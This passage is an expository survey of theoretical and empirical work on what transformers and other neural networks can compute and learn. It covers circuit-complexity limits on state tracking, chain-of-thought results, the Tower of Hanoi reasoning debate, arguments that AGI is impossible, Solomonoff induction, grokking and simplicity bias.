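If A is false, only b and its reversal happen, and they cancel. Likewise, a and its reversal cancel if B is false. If both statements are true, the four shuffles together move the objects around the cycle 1→3→2→5→4→1. So the objects end up out of place exactly when "A and B" is true. Because the result is a cycle through all five positions, it can serve as shuffle a or b in a larger calculation once the positions are renamed. Adding a fixed shuffle at the end gives "not". Each level of logic makes the sequence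 about four times as long, so ten levels take about a million shuffles. With fewer than five objects, repeating this method eventually makes everything cancel.

A fixed-depth threshold circuit that could track five objects through any number of shuffles could therefore solve every problem in NC1, so TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes are different.

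This limit also applies to typical sequences, unlike Blum and Rivest's theorem about training, which covered only the worst case. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves, under a slightly stronger assumption, that circuits of this kind also fail on random sequences. The basic reason is that adding a random shuffle to each step and undoing it in the next disguises a hard sequence as a random one.

### Whether the assumption is still unproved

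The conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ was still open in late 2026. Two papers from November 2026, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* and *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, state it as an assumption.

This needed checking because AI has recently settled many old questions in the field. In *Podcast about the Topic*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes that the 372 mathematical results OpenAI released in October did not include P ≠ NP. He also reports that an OpenAI model later refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long a certain logic problem takes to solve. It is therefore unsafe to rely on an unproven conjecture just because it is widely believed.

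A more recent result comes closer but leaves the conjecture open. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) describes a proof, hidden in an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication, that the number of logic gates needed to check whether all the items in a list are different grows faster than the list. Researchers had sought such a bound for general circuits since the early 1970s. But a shallow circuit can do this task by comparing every pair of items at once, so the result doesn't identify a problem that needs more layers.

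If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, the theorem would no longer rule out tracking five cups in one pass, though the circuit might still be far too large to build.

### Writing down each arrangement

Merrill and Sabharwal noted that their theorem does not cover a model that reads its own output. Such a model can write down the arrangement of the cups after every swap. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements and there are ten possible swaps, so each new line requires only a lookup in a table of 1,200 entries, which the model can do in one pass. A thousand swaps then take a thousand lines of text instead of extra layers.

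In 2023 Guhao Feng and colleagues proved that a transformer of constant size can do arithmetic and solve systems of linear equations by writing out the steps. They also proved that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, a fixed-depth transformer of reasonable size can't always give the answers directly.

Merrill and Sabharwal then worked out how much text is needed, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the chain of thought adds little. If it grows in proportion to the length, transformers can solve the cups problem. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, they can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. They can't go beyond P because an ordinary computer can simulate each step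 efficiently.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a more exact result, proving that T steps of text are enough for a transformer to simulate a circuit with T gates. The model can write the value of one gate at a time and look back at earlier values when it needs them.

Writing a thousand lines of text takes far more computation than writing one short answer, and one wrong line can spoil all the later ones. *Learning to Read Events* avoids this by having the language model read each event while an added component keeps track of the state exactly. A transformer can also run the same layers repeatedly before writing anything. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), such looped transformers can carry out any deterministic calculation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds.

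### A few more layers

Minsky and Papert's connectedness problem has a modern version, which is to decide whether a path joins two points in a graph, a set of points with links between some of them. Under common conjectures, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for graphs of every size. But Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that a transformer with d layers can do it for any graph with up to

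2^((d − 20)/2)

points. Forty layers are enough for 1,024 points, and GPT-3's 96 would be enough for about 270 billion. Each round doubles the length of the paths the network can detect, so a graph with twice as many points needs only two more layers.

Depth is therefore unlikely to be the first limit a model reaches. The construction also uses n³ blank tokens as working space for a graph of n points, or about a billion tokens for 1,024 points. A model limited to a million tokens could handle only about 100 points this way and would need just 34 layers.

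Other architectures do worse on the same problem. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) compares transformers with graph neural networks that send messages only along a graph's links. Attention can connect any two tokens directly, whereas information in those networks moves one link per layer, so the number of layers they need grows as a power of the graph's size.

### What training finds

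These theorems concern the weights a network could have, which may differ from the ones it learns. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* tests this difference with StateBench, a set of tasks in which a model must track changes to several variables. It compares small transformers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network that keeps a fixed-size grid of numbers and updates it after each token.

A simple case shows what that update can do. Suppose the memory holds two numbers, u and v. One possible update replaces them with

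u − β(u − v)/2 and v + β(u − v)/2

where β is a number that the network computes from the current token. If u is 10, v is 4 and β is 1, both become 7, and the network can no longer tell which was which. If β is 2, they become 4 and 10, which is a swap. The original design keeps β between 0 and 1. Letting it go up to 2 is enough, in theory, for Gated DeltaNet to track any system with a fixed number of states, including the five cups.

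Each network had 275 million weights and trained on sequences of 8 to 256 changes. The tests went up to 64,000 changes.

| Kind of change | Example | Transformers | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A variable gets a permanent value | let x = 4 | Good at training lengths, worse on much longer sequences | Correct at every length |
| A new value replaces the old one | x = 2 | Good at training lengths, worse on much longer sequences | Correct at every length |
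| The new value depends on the old one | x = x + 5 | Worse on longer sequences | Correct at every length |
| Two variables exchange values | swap x and y | Not fully learned even at training lengths | Correct at training lengths, worse on longer sequences |

The last row matches the theory for transformers but not for Gated DeltaNet. The version of Gated DeltaNet with β up to 2 can represent a solution that works at every length, but the solution it learned stopped working at about ten times the training length.

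The result in the third row is also surprising, because an earlier theorem says that recurrent networks of this type can't even compute parity if β is at most 1. Yet the trained networks handled "x = x + 5", which wraps around at a maximum value and is therefore closely related to parity. The theorem assumed exact arithmetic, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* proves that the rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can make parity possible. So a proof about what an idealized network can't compute may not hold for a real network that differs only in rounding.

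The training data also affect which method a network learns. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) analyzes a simplified transformer that can follow paths of up to 3^L links with L layers, or 27 links with three layers. The network learns a correct algorithm if most training graphs are within that range, but if most are beyond it, the network learns to guess from how many links each point has. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) finds that rewarding only correct final answers can teach a small transformer to follow a path step by step in a chain of thought, but only if the training includes enough short problems.

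Transformers may also need an impractical amount of data. *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (2026) cites experiments by Shakerinava and colleagues in which transformers needed far more examples than recurrent networks as the number of states and the sequence length grew. What the transformers learned at one length barely helped at others, and sometimes hurt performance.

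### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, the best-known experiment on this subject. They gave language models four puzzles whose size they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved jumping checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging blocks.

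On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but neither kind solved any of the large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which they failed, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, even though they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

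The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. The AI researcher Alex Lawsen replied that models can't write out the longest solutions within their output limits, but that they could solve the fifteen-disk puzzle by writing a short program. He had written the reply with an AI model, partly as a joke, and later acknowledged that it contained mistakes. He was right about the limits for the largest puzzles. At about ten tokens per move, the fifteen-disk solution takes some 330,000 tokens, while the models could write at most about 64,000. But the ten-disk solution takes only about 10,000 tokens, and the models already failed at that size.

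A small error rate could explain part of that. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it solves the puzzle with seven disks 88% of the time, with ten disks 36% of the time and with twelve disks less than 2% of the time. A steady error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse, but it doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

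Lawsen's other, stronger objection was that Apple had counted the models' answers as failures on some river puzzles that had no solution. Under the rules, a boat for three can't take six or more pairs across. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in July 2025 using only solvable river puzzles, and models solved some with more than 100 pairs. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages.

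That November, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. They asked an ordinary small language model for one move at a time, repeated each question, and accepted a move only when it was far enough ahead in the votes. The result shows that the earlier collapse was not a limit on systems built from transformers. But people designed the procedure and supplied the strategy, so it isn't evidence that the model could have organized the work itself.

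StateBench is a newer test in which every case is solvable and the answers are short. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all did well when values were fixed or replaced outright. When values depended on earlier ones or variables exchanged values, all four fell to chance accuracy between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input. This is good evidence that leading models still can't reliably track a complicated state over a long text. But the TC0 theorem can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't apply to a model that writes down each state. Any of these models could also write a program of a few lines that does the task perfectly.

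The weakness matters outside puzzles. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* measured how often changing one variable partway through a real Python function could affect its final output. In many functions, a change at nearly any step could do so, as in the harder StateBench tasks. A model that predicts what code will do without running it therefore faces a similar problem.

### How much a better architecture saves

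Before transformers, the usual network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with adjustable gates that control what it keeps in memory. An LSTM can track states in order but has to fit everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. A transformer can look back at any earlier token.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI compared LSTMs with transformers in the work that introduced scaling laws for language models. LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers of the same size. But the LSTMs' predictions stopped improving after roughly 100 tokens of context, while the transformers' predictions kept improving with more.

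The same study found that, among transformers, shape had little effect on loss. A network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This is hard to reconcile with the theorems showing that depth matters, unless most tokens in ordinary text need few sequential steps. A small difference in average loss could then hide a large difference on the few tokens that need many steps.

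In 2022 Yi Tay and colleagues at Google trained ten architectures at a range of sizes. The best one at a small size was often not the best at a larger size, so a forecaster who had compared them only at small sizes could easily have chosen the wrong one. The ordinary transformer improved most consistently with size, and some designs that simplified attention to save computation fell behind as they grew.

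Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) used this dependence on size to explain a gap in estimates of algorithmic progress. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from small transformers and found that together these accounted for a factor of less than ten. Other improvements they found in the literature added at most another factor of ten.

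Most of the missing gain came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, whose advantage grows with training compute. Suppose, for illustration, that an LSTM needs C^1.25 operations to match a transformer trained with C operations, ignoring constants. If the transformer's compute grows 10,000-fold, the LSTM's must grow 100,000-fold to match it, so the transformer's advantage grows tenfold without any new idea. Including such effects, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 6,930, and the switch to transformers contributed more than half of that on a logarithmic scale.

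This estimate extrapolates from small experiments, since nobody has trained an LSTM with the computing power of a 2023 language model. If it is roughly right, it supports Yudkowsky's complaint about treating algorithmic progress as a steady rate, because the full savings in compute from one 2017 invention came only years later, when developers could train larger models. It would also mean forecasters can't assume the next six years will bring similar savings unless training compute keeps growing or someone finds another architecture with a better exponent.

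### Evidence that architectures converge

In other comparisons, the choice of architecture seems to matter much less. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at DeepMind trained convolutional networks, the family AlexNet belongs to, with as much computation as the leading image transformers had used. The convolutional networks did about as well on ImageNet, so much of the transformers' apparent advantage on images had come from larger training runs.

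In 2024, Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia compared text models with eight billion weights. A modern recurrent design called Mamba-2 matched or beat a transformer on many standard tests but did worse at copying from its input, such as when looking up a number in a phone book. A hybrid in which only about 7% of the layers used attention beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 percentage points.

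Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that different networks also come to represent the world in similar ways as they improve. They compared which inputs each network represents as most alike, and found that better language models matched image models more closely. But the match was still weak, at about 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1.

These findings are compatible with a large gain from replacing the LSTM. Researchers mostly test designs that have already compared well with transformers, so the candidates are all good. Among these designs, training data and compute seem to affect average performance more than architecture does. Architecture still matters for particular skills. Attention helps with recall and recurrence helps with state tracking, which is why several recent models combine them. The TC0 limit also helped motivate new recurrent designs such as the one in *M2RNN* (2026).

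### Forecasting when the design can change

A forecaster who hears that transformers can't do something should find out how small a change would remove the limit. To decide whether a graph is connected, a transformer needs two more layers each time the graph doubles in size. To track the five cups, it needs to write one line of text per swap, and a recurrent network needs only a different range for a single number. None of these changes requires a new theory of intelligence, so the theorems are weak evidence against general AI from neural networks, and only slightly stronger evidence against getting it from transformers.

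The parallelism tradeoff is harder to avoid, because it would apply to any architecture that handles a whole text at once. But people aren't fast at sequential work either. By Sutskever's figure for how fast neurons fire, a brain can perform only about 100 sequential steps a second. A transformer with 100 layers that writes 50 tokens a second performs 5,000. This comparison overstates the transformer's advantage, since its last layer's results reach its first layer only through the token it writes, which carries about 17 bits. Even so, if such a model falls short of people, a shortage of sequential steps is unlikely to be the reason.

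Limits on representation can also disappear quickly. Merrill and Sabharwal published their theorem in July 2022, and in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write long chains of thought. Merrill and colleagues proved in 2024 that popular recurrent designs such as Mamba share the transformer's limit on state tracking. By April 2026, Olmo Hybrid, a hybrid language model with seven billion weights, had recurrent layers that can represent a solution.

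*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* tested that model after its ordinary training on text and code and found that the model still did no better than chance at tracking variables that swap values, even in short sequences. Changing the architecture had removed the theoretical obstacle within about two years, but training had not taught the model to use the new ability.

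## 2022 to 2026: Whether training can find general intelligence

General intelligence might be something a network can have in principle but training doesn't find, like the skill that Olmo Hybrid failed to learn. One group of skeptics has published a proof that learning to behave like a person is computationally intractable, meaning that the time and data required grow too fast for any computer to keep up. Others argue that human behavior is too irregular for any model to capture. Optimists can point to experiments in which networks trained only on examples learned compact, general methods instead of memorizing answers.

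### A proof about learning from human behavior

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. They make the job unrealistically easy by giving Ingenia perfect data, any learning method anyone will ever invent, and the knowledge that a suitable program exists.

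The data are pairs (s, b), where s is a situation described in n bits and b is something a person might do in it. For each situation, B_s is the set of human-like behaviors, and B is the set of all possible behaviors. There is also a limit, K, on the length of the program. The task, AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A within that limit for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat it. The margin can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. For example, if situations are 1,000 bits long, one of two possible behaviors is right, and the margin is 1/n, the program has to be right only 50.1% of the time. The learning method needs only a similarly small probability of finding such a program.

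The proof connects this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver is given examples with yes-or-no labels and promised that either some fast program of at most k bits predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling these cases apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. Someone could then try to solve the puzzle by treating the labels as behaviors, running the method many times, and testing each resulting program on fresh examples. For illustration, suppose that whenever a perfect program exists, one run in ten produces a program that is right 60% of the time. The chance that 100 runs all fail to produce one is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. On 10,000 fresh examples, a program that is right 60% of the time gets about 6,000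 right, while one that only guesses almost always gets between 4,750 and 5,250. A score near 6,000 therefore shows that a perfect program exists, and if all 100 scores are near 5,000, there almost certainly isn't one. The method would quickly solve a problem believed to have no fast solution, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists.

They conclude from this that any AI engineers build in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and that it will be wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They also argue that learning human abilities one at a time would not help. If engineers could quickly learn the parts and quickly combine them, they could quickly learn the whole, which the theorem rules out.

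### Hard in general or hard for people

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identified a serious gap in the proof. The proof works only if the learning method succeeds on every distribution of data that a computer can sample efficiently. Ingenia needs a method that succeeds on human behavior, and such a method might be useless on Hirahara's examples. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn everything that a fast program can compute. Computer scientists have known results of this kind since the 1980s.

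The proof doesn't depend on the data coming from people. The same steps would "prove" that a computer can't learn to classify ImageNet photographs, though AlexNet learned to do so in 2012. Guerzhoy also gives an easier task that a single unit can do, deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

NP-complete problems show why the difference matters. The best known is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. It is hard in general, but a fast method always works if every clause of the formula contains at most two variables. The general result therefore doesn't show that a particular formula is hard, which would take an argument about that formula. Blum and Rivest's theorem about training a three-unit network has the same limitation.

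Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because Ingenia's conditions are so favorable. But they also made the task harder in one way, by requiring a method that works on any data at all, so their result is not a lower bound for the original task.

Children are another reason for doubt, because they learn to behave like people. The formal problem allows any learning method, including one that starts with a child's brain, so if no fast method could learn human behavior, children couldn't learn it either. Children may succeed because they are born with the right inductive biases, which evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find. The difficulty would then lie in finding good biases, and the theorem doesn't establish how hard that is for engineers.

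Language models also meet the theorem's very low standard on writing, a large sample of human behavior. Chinchilla's scaling formula implies that the model typically gives the writer's actual next token a probability of about 14%, while a random guess among tens of thousands of tokens would be right less than 0.01% of the time. Transformers also predict better when given more of the preceding text, so a longer description of the situation helps them. Writing is only part of what people do, but it is hard to see why the theorem would apply to human behavior as a whole and not to writing.

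Someone could try to repair the proof by showing that human behavior includes unlearnable cases. People can carry out algorithms, including cryptographic ones that scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can work out the rule from the results. Guerzhoy points out that people usually need pen and paper to do this. Learning may be much easier if the data include the written steps. Without those steps, the task may be unlearnable, but that may not matter, because no person could learn it from such data either. A repair would also need a mathematical definition of "human-like" and an account of the learner's inductive biases. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to show that human behavior can be learned, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

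Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij restated their conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describing the AI systems of the near future as decoys that careful tests can expose. They still don't show that human behavior is one of the hard cases, which their conclusion requires. Radboud University's notice about the article quotes Guest comparing AI models to tide tables, which people used long before they knew what caused the tides. The tables don't explain the tides, so this is a good argument against the cognitive reading of networks. But the tables did predict the tides, so the comparison gives no reason to think that a machine must understand the mind before it can do what people do.

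### Human behavior as a non-ergodic process

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) argues that AGI is impossible because computers can only run models, and no adequate model of human intelligence can exist. On this view, intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. That system keeps evolving and never settles into a fixed range of states, and mathematics can describe such systems only partially and for limited purposes.

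The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if its average over one long run equals its average across all possible runs. Rolling a die is ergodic because one person who rolls it thousands of times averages about 3.5, and so do thousands of people who each roll it once.

Their example of a non-ergodic process, taken from Ole Peters, is a repeated gamble. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But the wealth of a single player who wins as often as they lose shrinks by about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. If everyone starts with $100, a few enormous winners raise the average to about $13,150 after 100 rounds, while the typical player has 52 cents.

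The usual guarantee that a model with low training error will also do well on new data assumes that both the training data and the new data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because it is non-ergodic and the future keeps departing from the past, so low training error doesn't guarantee good performance later.

But the gamble itself is easy to model. A learner that watches a few hundred rounds can work out the two multipliers and the odds, then predict both the $13,150 average and the typical player's 52 cents. The example shows that a process can be non-ergodic and still predictable in the ways that matter, though Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that it is much simpler than a real complex system and that it doesn't show that such systems can be modeled. The obstacle to modeling complex systems must be some other property,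 and they don't say how much of that property makes a useful model impossible.

The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean failure. No model captures the atmosphere perfectly, and small errors grow until a forecast for a particular day next month is nearly worthless, but forecasts for the next few days are good enough to plan around. By Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, people don't have such a guarantee either.

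The main difficulty for the argument is human behavior. Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. Adequate behavior therefore doesn't require an accurate model of the surrounding world. For example, a person who joins an argument between friends can't predict the conversation but often manages to say something sensible. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a brain doesn't run a model, whereas a computer has to. But a computer's program can be a procedure for choosing actions that are good enough, and it needn't describe every process those actions affect.

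### Universal approximation and the physics of brains

Landgrebe and Smith also answer two theoretical arguments for AGI. One appeals to the universal approximation theorem. They object that the theorem has limits concerning training and the range of inputs, which is true, and that it assumes a fixed function to approximate. The second objection is weaker, because a function can take the whole history of a conversation as its input. The rule that relates the meaning of "yes" to what came before may change very little, even though the meaning itself changes from one moment to the next.

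The other argument starts from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. This idea, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, requires a quantum computer. If the brain is a finite physical system, a computer could therefore simulate it and do anything it does.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the mind is physical but make three objections. The principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. A simulation would need the equations and the exact starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody could measure. Even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict the open environment around it.

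The point about measurement is a good one, and it shows why the argument from physics doesn't help an engineer. Like the proof that a recurrent network can run any program, that argument establishes only that a suitable computation exists. The last objection, though, sets too high a standard. A human life is also a single course of events, and people can't predict their environment perfectly. A machine that behaved as one particular person would behave in every new situation would be an AGI by almost any definition.

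### Benchmarks and new problems

Landgrebe and Smith also distrust test results. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems on which leading models scored about 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after examining 138 problems that a strong model often failed and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that uses code unavailable to the public, leading models scored only about 23% when it came out, although its tasks are also longer and harder.

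They cite similar evidence about other tests. Some commercial models could guess the wording of a hidden wrong answer in a multiple-choice question, which is hard to do unless the question was in their training data. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method reliably detects such contamination in all circumstances. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. This fits Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

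These are sound reasons to discount a benchmark score, but errors in a benchmark can also lower scores. Some of the flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith also say that a bad test of an ability doesn't show that the ability is missing.

They do make a testable prediction, that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training. Taken literally, this is already false. With 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible sequences of 20 tokens, so almost any long passage a model reads or writes is new.

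A more charitable version is that models can't solve problems that differ in kind from those they trained on. The mathematical results are strong evidence against this claim. The 2025 Olympiad problems were new to the models that reached the gold-medal standard, and no training data could have contained the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture, because nobody knew it. The leading models' very low first scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games are evidence for the claim.

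Landgrebe and Smith could reply that they would expect machines to do well at mathematics, since its rules are fixed and explicit. That would be a reasonable defense of their view about dialogue and social life, but they would have to give up the broader claim about new sequences of tokens. They would also need evidence from the areas where they still expect machines to fail.

### Solomonoff induction

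To generalize to new problems, a learner has to prefer some explanations of its data to others. Ray Solomonoff described an ideal version of this preference in the 1960s. His learner considers every computer program that might be producing the data. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The learner discards the programs that the data contradict and predicts what comes next by a weighted vote of the rest.

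For example, suppose the data so far are 0101010101, a 10-bit program prints this pattern forever, and the shortest program that prints the same ten digits and then breaks the pattern has 25 bits. The first program then has 2^15 = 32,768 times as much weight as the second.

Given enough data, Solomonoff's mixture is guaranteed to predict almost as well, on average, as any rival program. Suppose the rival program is 1,000 bits long. The mixture includes it with a weight of 2^(−1000), so the probability that the mixture gives to the actual data is at least 2^(−1000) times the rival's. The mixture's total loss, measured in bits, is therefore at most 1,000 bits worse, however long the data go on. Over a million predictions, this is at most 0.001 bits per prediction. The guarantee doesn't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem, because it only compares the mixture with other programs, and they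 all do badly on data without a pattern.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, since there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever print its next digit. Known approximations take exponentially long. But the guarantee shows that a preference for short programs, together with enough data, is sufficient to learn any pattern a computer can produce. The question is then whether gradient descent, which nobody designed to search for programs, has a similar preference.

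### A network that learned to add on a clock

The best evidence that training sometimes finds a general solution comes from small networks that learn arithmetic. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a network could memorize its training examples and then, much later, suddenly begin to get new ones right. They called this grokking. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network did it.

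Their network was a small transformer that had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of those right but did very badly on the others. With much more training on the same examples, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

By then the network was using trigonometry. A clock face illustrates the method, with 12 in place of 113. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. This is correct, since 9 + 5 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12.

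The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle and combines them with identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

For 9 and 5, this gives 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60 degrees. The network then scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the difference between c's angle and the sum of the two input angles. The score is 1 for the correct answer, 0.866 for its neighbors and −1 for the number on the opposite side of the clock.

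With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbors of the correct answer score 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer itself. To separate them, the network uses several circles at once, with the numbers spaced differently on each. If each step on a second circle covers 40/113 of a full turn, a neighbor scores −0.61 there, which brings its total to about 0.39, against 2 for the correct answer.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this explanation by removing parts of the calculation. Removing the trigonometric parts ruined the network's performance, while removing the rest did little harm. They also found that the method had begun forming gradually well before accuracy on new pairs jumped.

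The trigonometric method probably replaced the memorized answers because of weight decay, a common technique that steadily shrinks all the weights during training. Both methods fit the training data, so the error on those data can't explain the change. But the trigonometric method needs smaller weights than memorizing thousands of sums does, so the network kept moving toward it after the error was almost zero.

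This is direct proof that gradient descent can discover a general method that nobody described to it, though the network is tiny and the task has an unusually neat solution. Researchers have found less complete examples in larger networks. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues traced how an image network recognizes a car by combining detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, which are built from detectors for simpler shapes. The network reused its edge detectors to recognize many other things, as a programmer reuses a function. But nobody has explained more than a small part of a large language model this precisely.

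### A bias toward simple functions

Another approach is to measure which functions a network tends to compute, without trying to understand how. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis did this with a small network that had seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Its truth table has 128 rows, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. They set the weights at random ten billion times and recorded the resulting function each time.

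If all the functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any of them twice would be about 10^(−19). But simple functions, whose truth tables can be compressed into a short description, came up repeatedly. Many different settings of the weights produce the same simple function. For instance, a hidden unit that never fires has no effect on the output, so its weights can vary without changing what the network computes.

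These were random networks, and training might have removed the bias. Chris Mingard and colleagues tested this in 2021 by comparing how likely training is to find each function with how likely random weights are to produce it, counting only the random networks that fit the training data. The two sets of probabilities were very similar. The bias therefore seems to come mostly from how weights correspond to functions, and less from the details of the training method.

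In 2025 Mingard, Valle-Pérez and others varied the networks' bias toward simple functions. Certain networks lose much of this bias if their random starting weights are large, and these networks generalized worse on simple tasks. The researchers also explained why the strength of the bias matters. There are roughly 2^K functions whose shortest description is K bits long, so complicated functions vastly outnumber simple ones. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the lower probability of each complicated function offsets their greater number, and the choice between simple and complicated explanations can depend on the data. This weighting is very close to Solomonoff's. It also helps explain why the networks that memorized random labels could generalize from true ones, since random labels have no simple explanation.

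But a function can have a short program and still be very hard for a network to learn. Suppose the answer depends on whether the number of 1s among 50 particular inputs out of 100 is odd or even, and the learner isn't told which 50. A program for this takes a line or two. Yet a guess that identifies 49 of the 50 inputs correctly matches the true answer exactly half the time, the same as a random guess. Gradient descent relies on small improvements, and this problem offers almost none. An ordinary algebraic method solves it from little more than 100 examples. So networks are biased toward functions that are simple for networks, and these only partly overlap with the functions that have short programs.

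### Deep learning as program synthesis

Some researchers go further and combine this evidence into the hypothesis that deep learning works because it performs a practical form of program synthesis, which means searching for a program that fits given examples or requirements. On this view, training searches for simple programs built from small reusable parts. This is something like what Solomonoff described, but done in a reasonable amount of time. The idea is familiar at the leading AI companies, and its supporters published a detailed case for it on the forum LessWrong in January 2026.

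They argue that it explains several puzzles. Networks can handle images with a million inputs because the functions that matter are made of parts, and they generalize because training favors simple programs over memorized tables. Networks with different architectures may represent things similarly because they have learned similar programs.

The same supporters acknowledge two large gaps. One is that nobody has defined what program a set of weights contains. A program either has a certain subroutine or doesn't, but weights are continuous, so a network can change smoothly from the memorized table to the trigonometric method with no exact moment when the program switches. The definition also can't depend only on the network's outputs, because a complete table of sums and a method for adding would give the same answers.

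The other gap is in explaining how training finds good programs. Gradient descent only uses information about small changes to the current weights, and the loss doesn't include program length. Nobody knows why such a local process succeeds so often, when exhaustive searches through programs take exponentially long. One speculative proposal is that functions near each other in weight space are also related as programs, so training can build a complicated program out of simpler ones.

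Critics also point out that most trained networks look disorganized inside. Supporters reply by citing a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simple microprocessor running video games. The methods failed to reveal how the processor worked. This is a fair reason not to conclude that a network has no structure just because nobody can see it. But looking inside networks can't really test the hypothesis if tidy networks count as evidence for it and messy ones never count against it.

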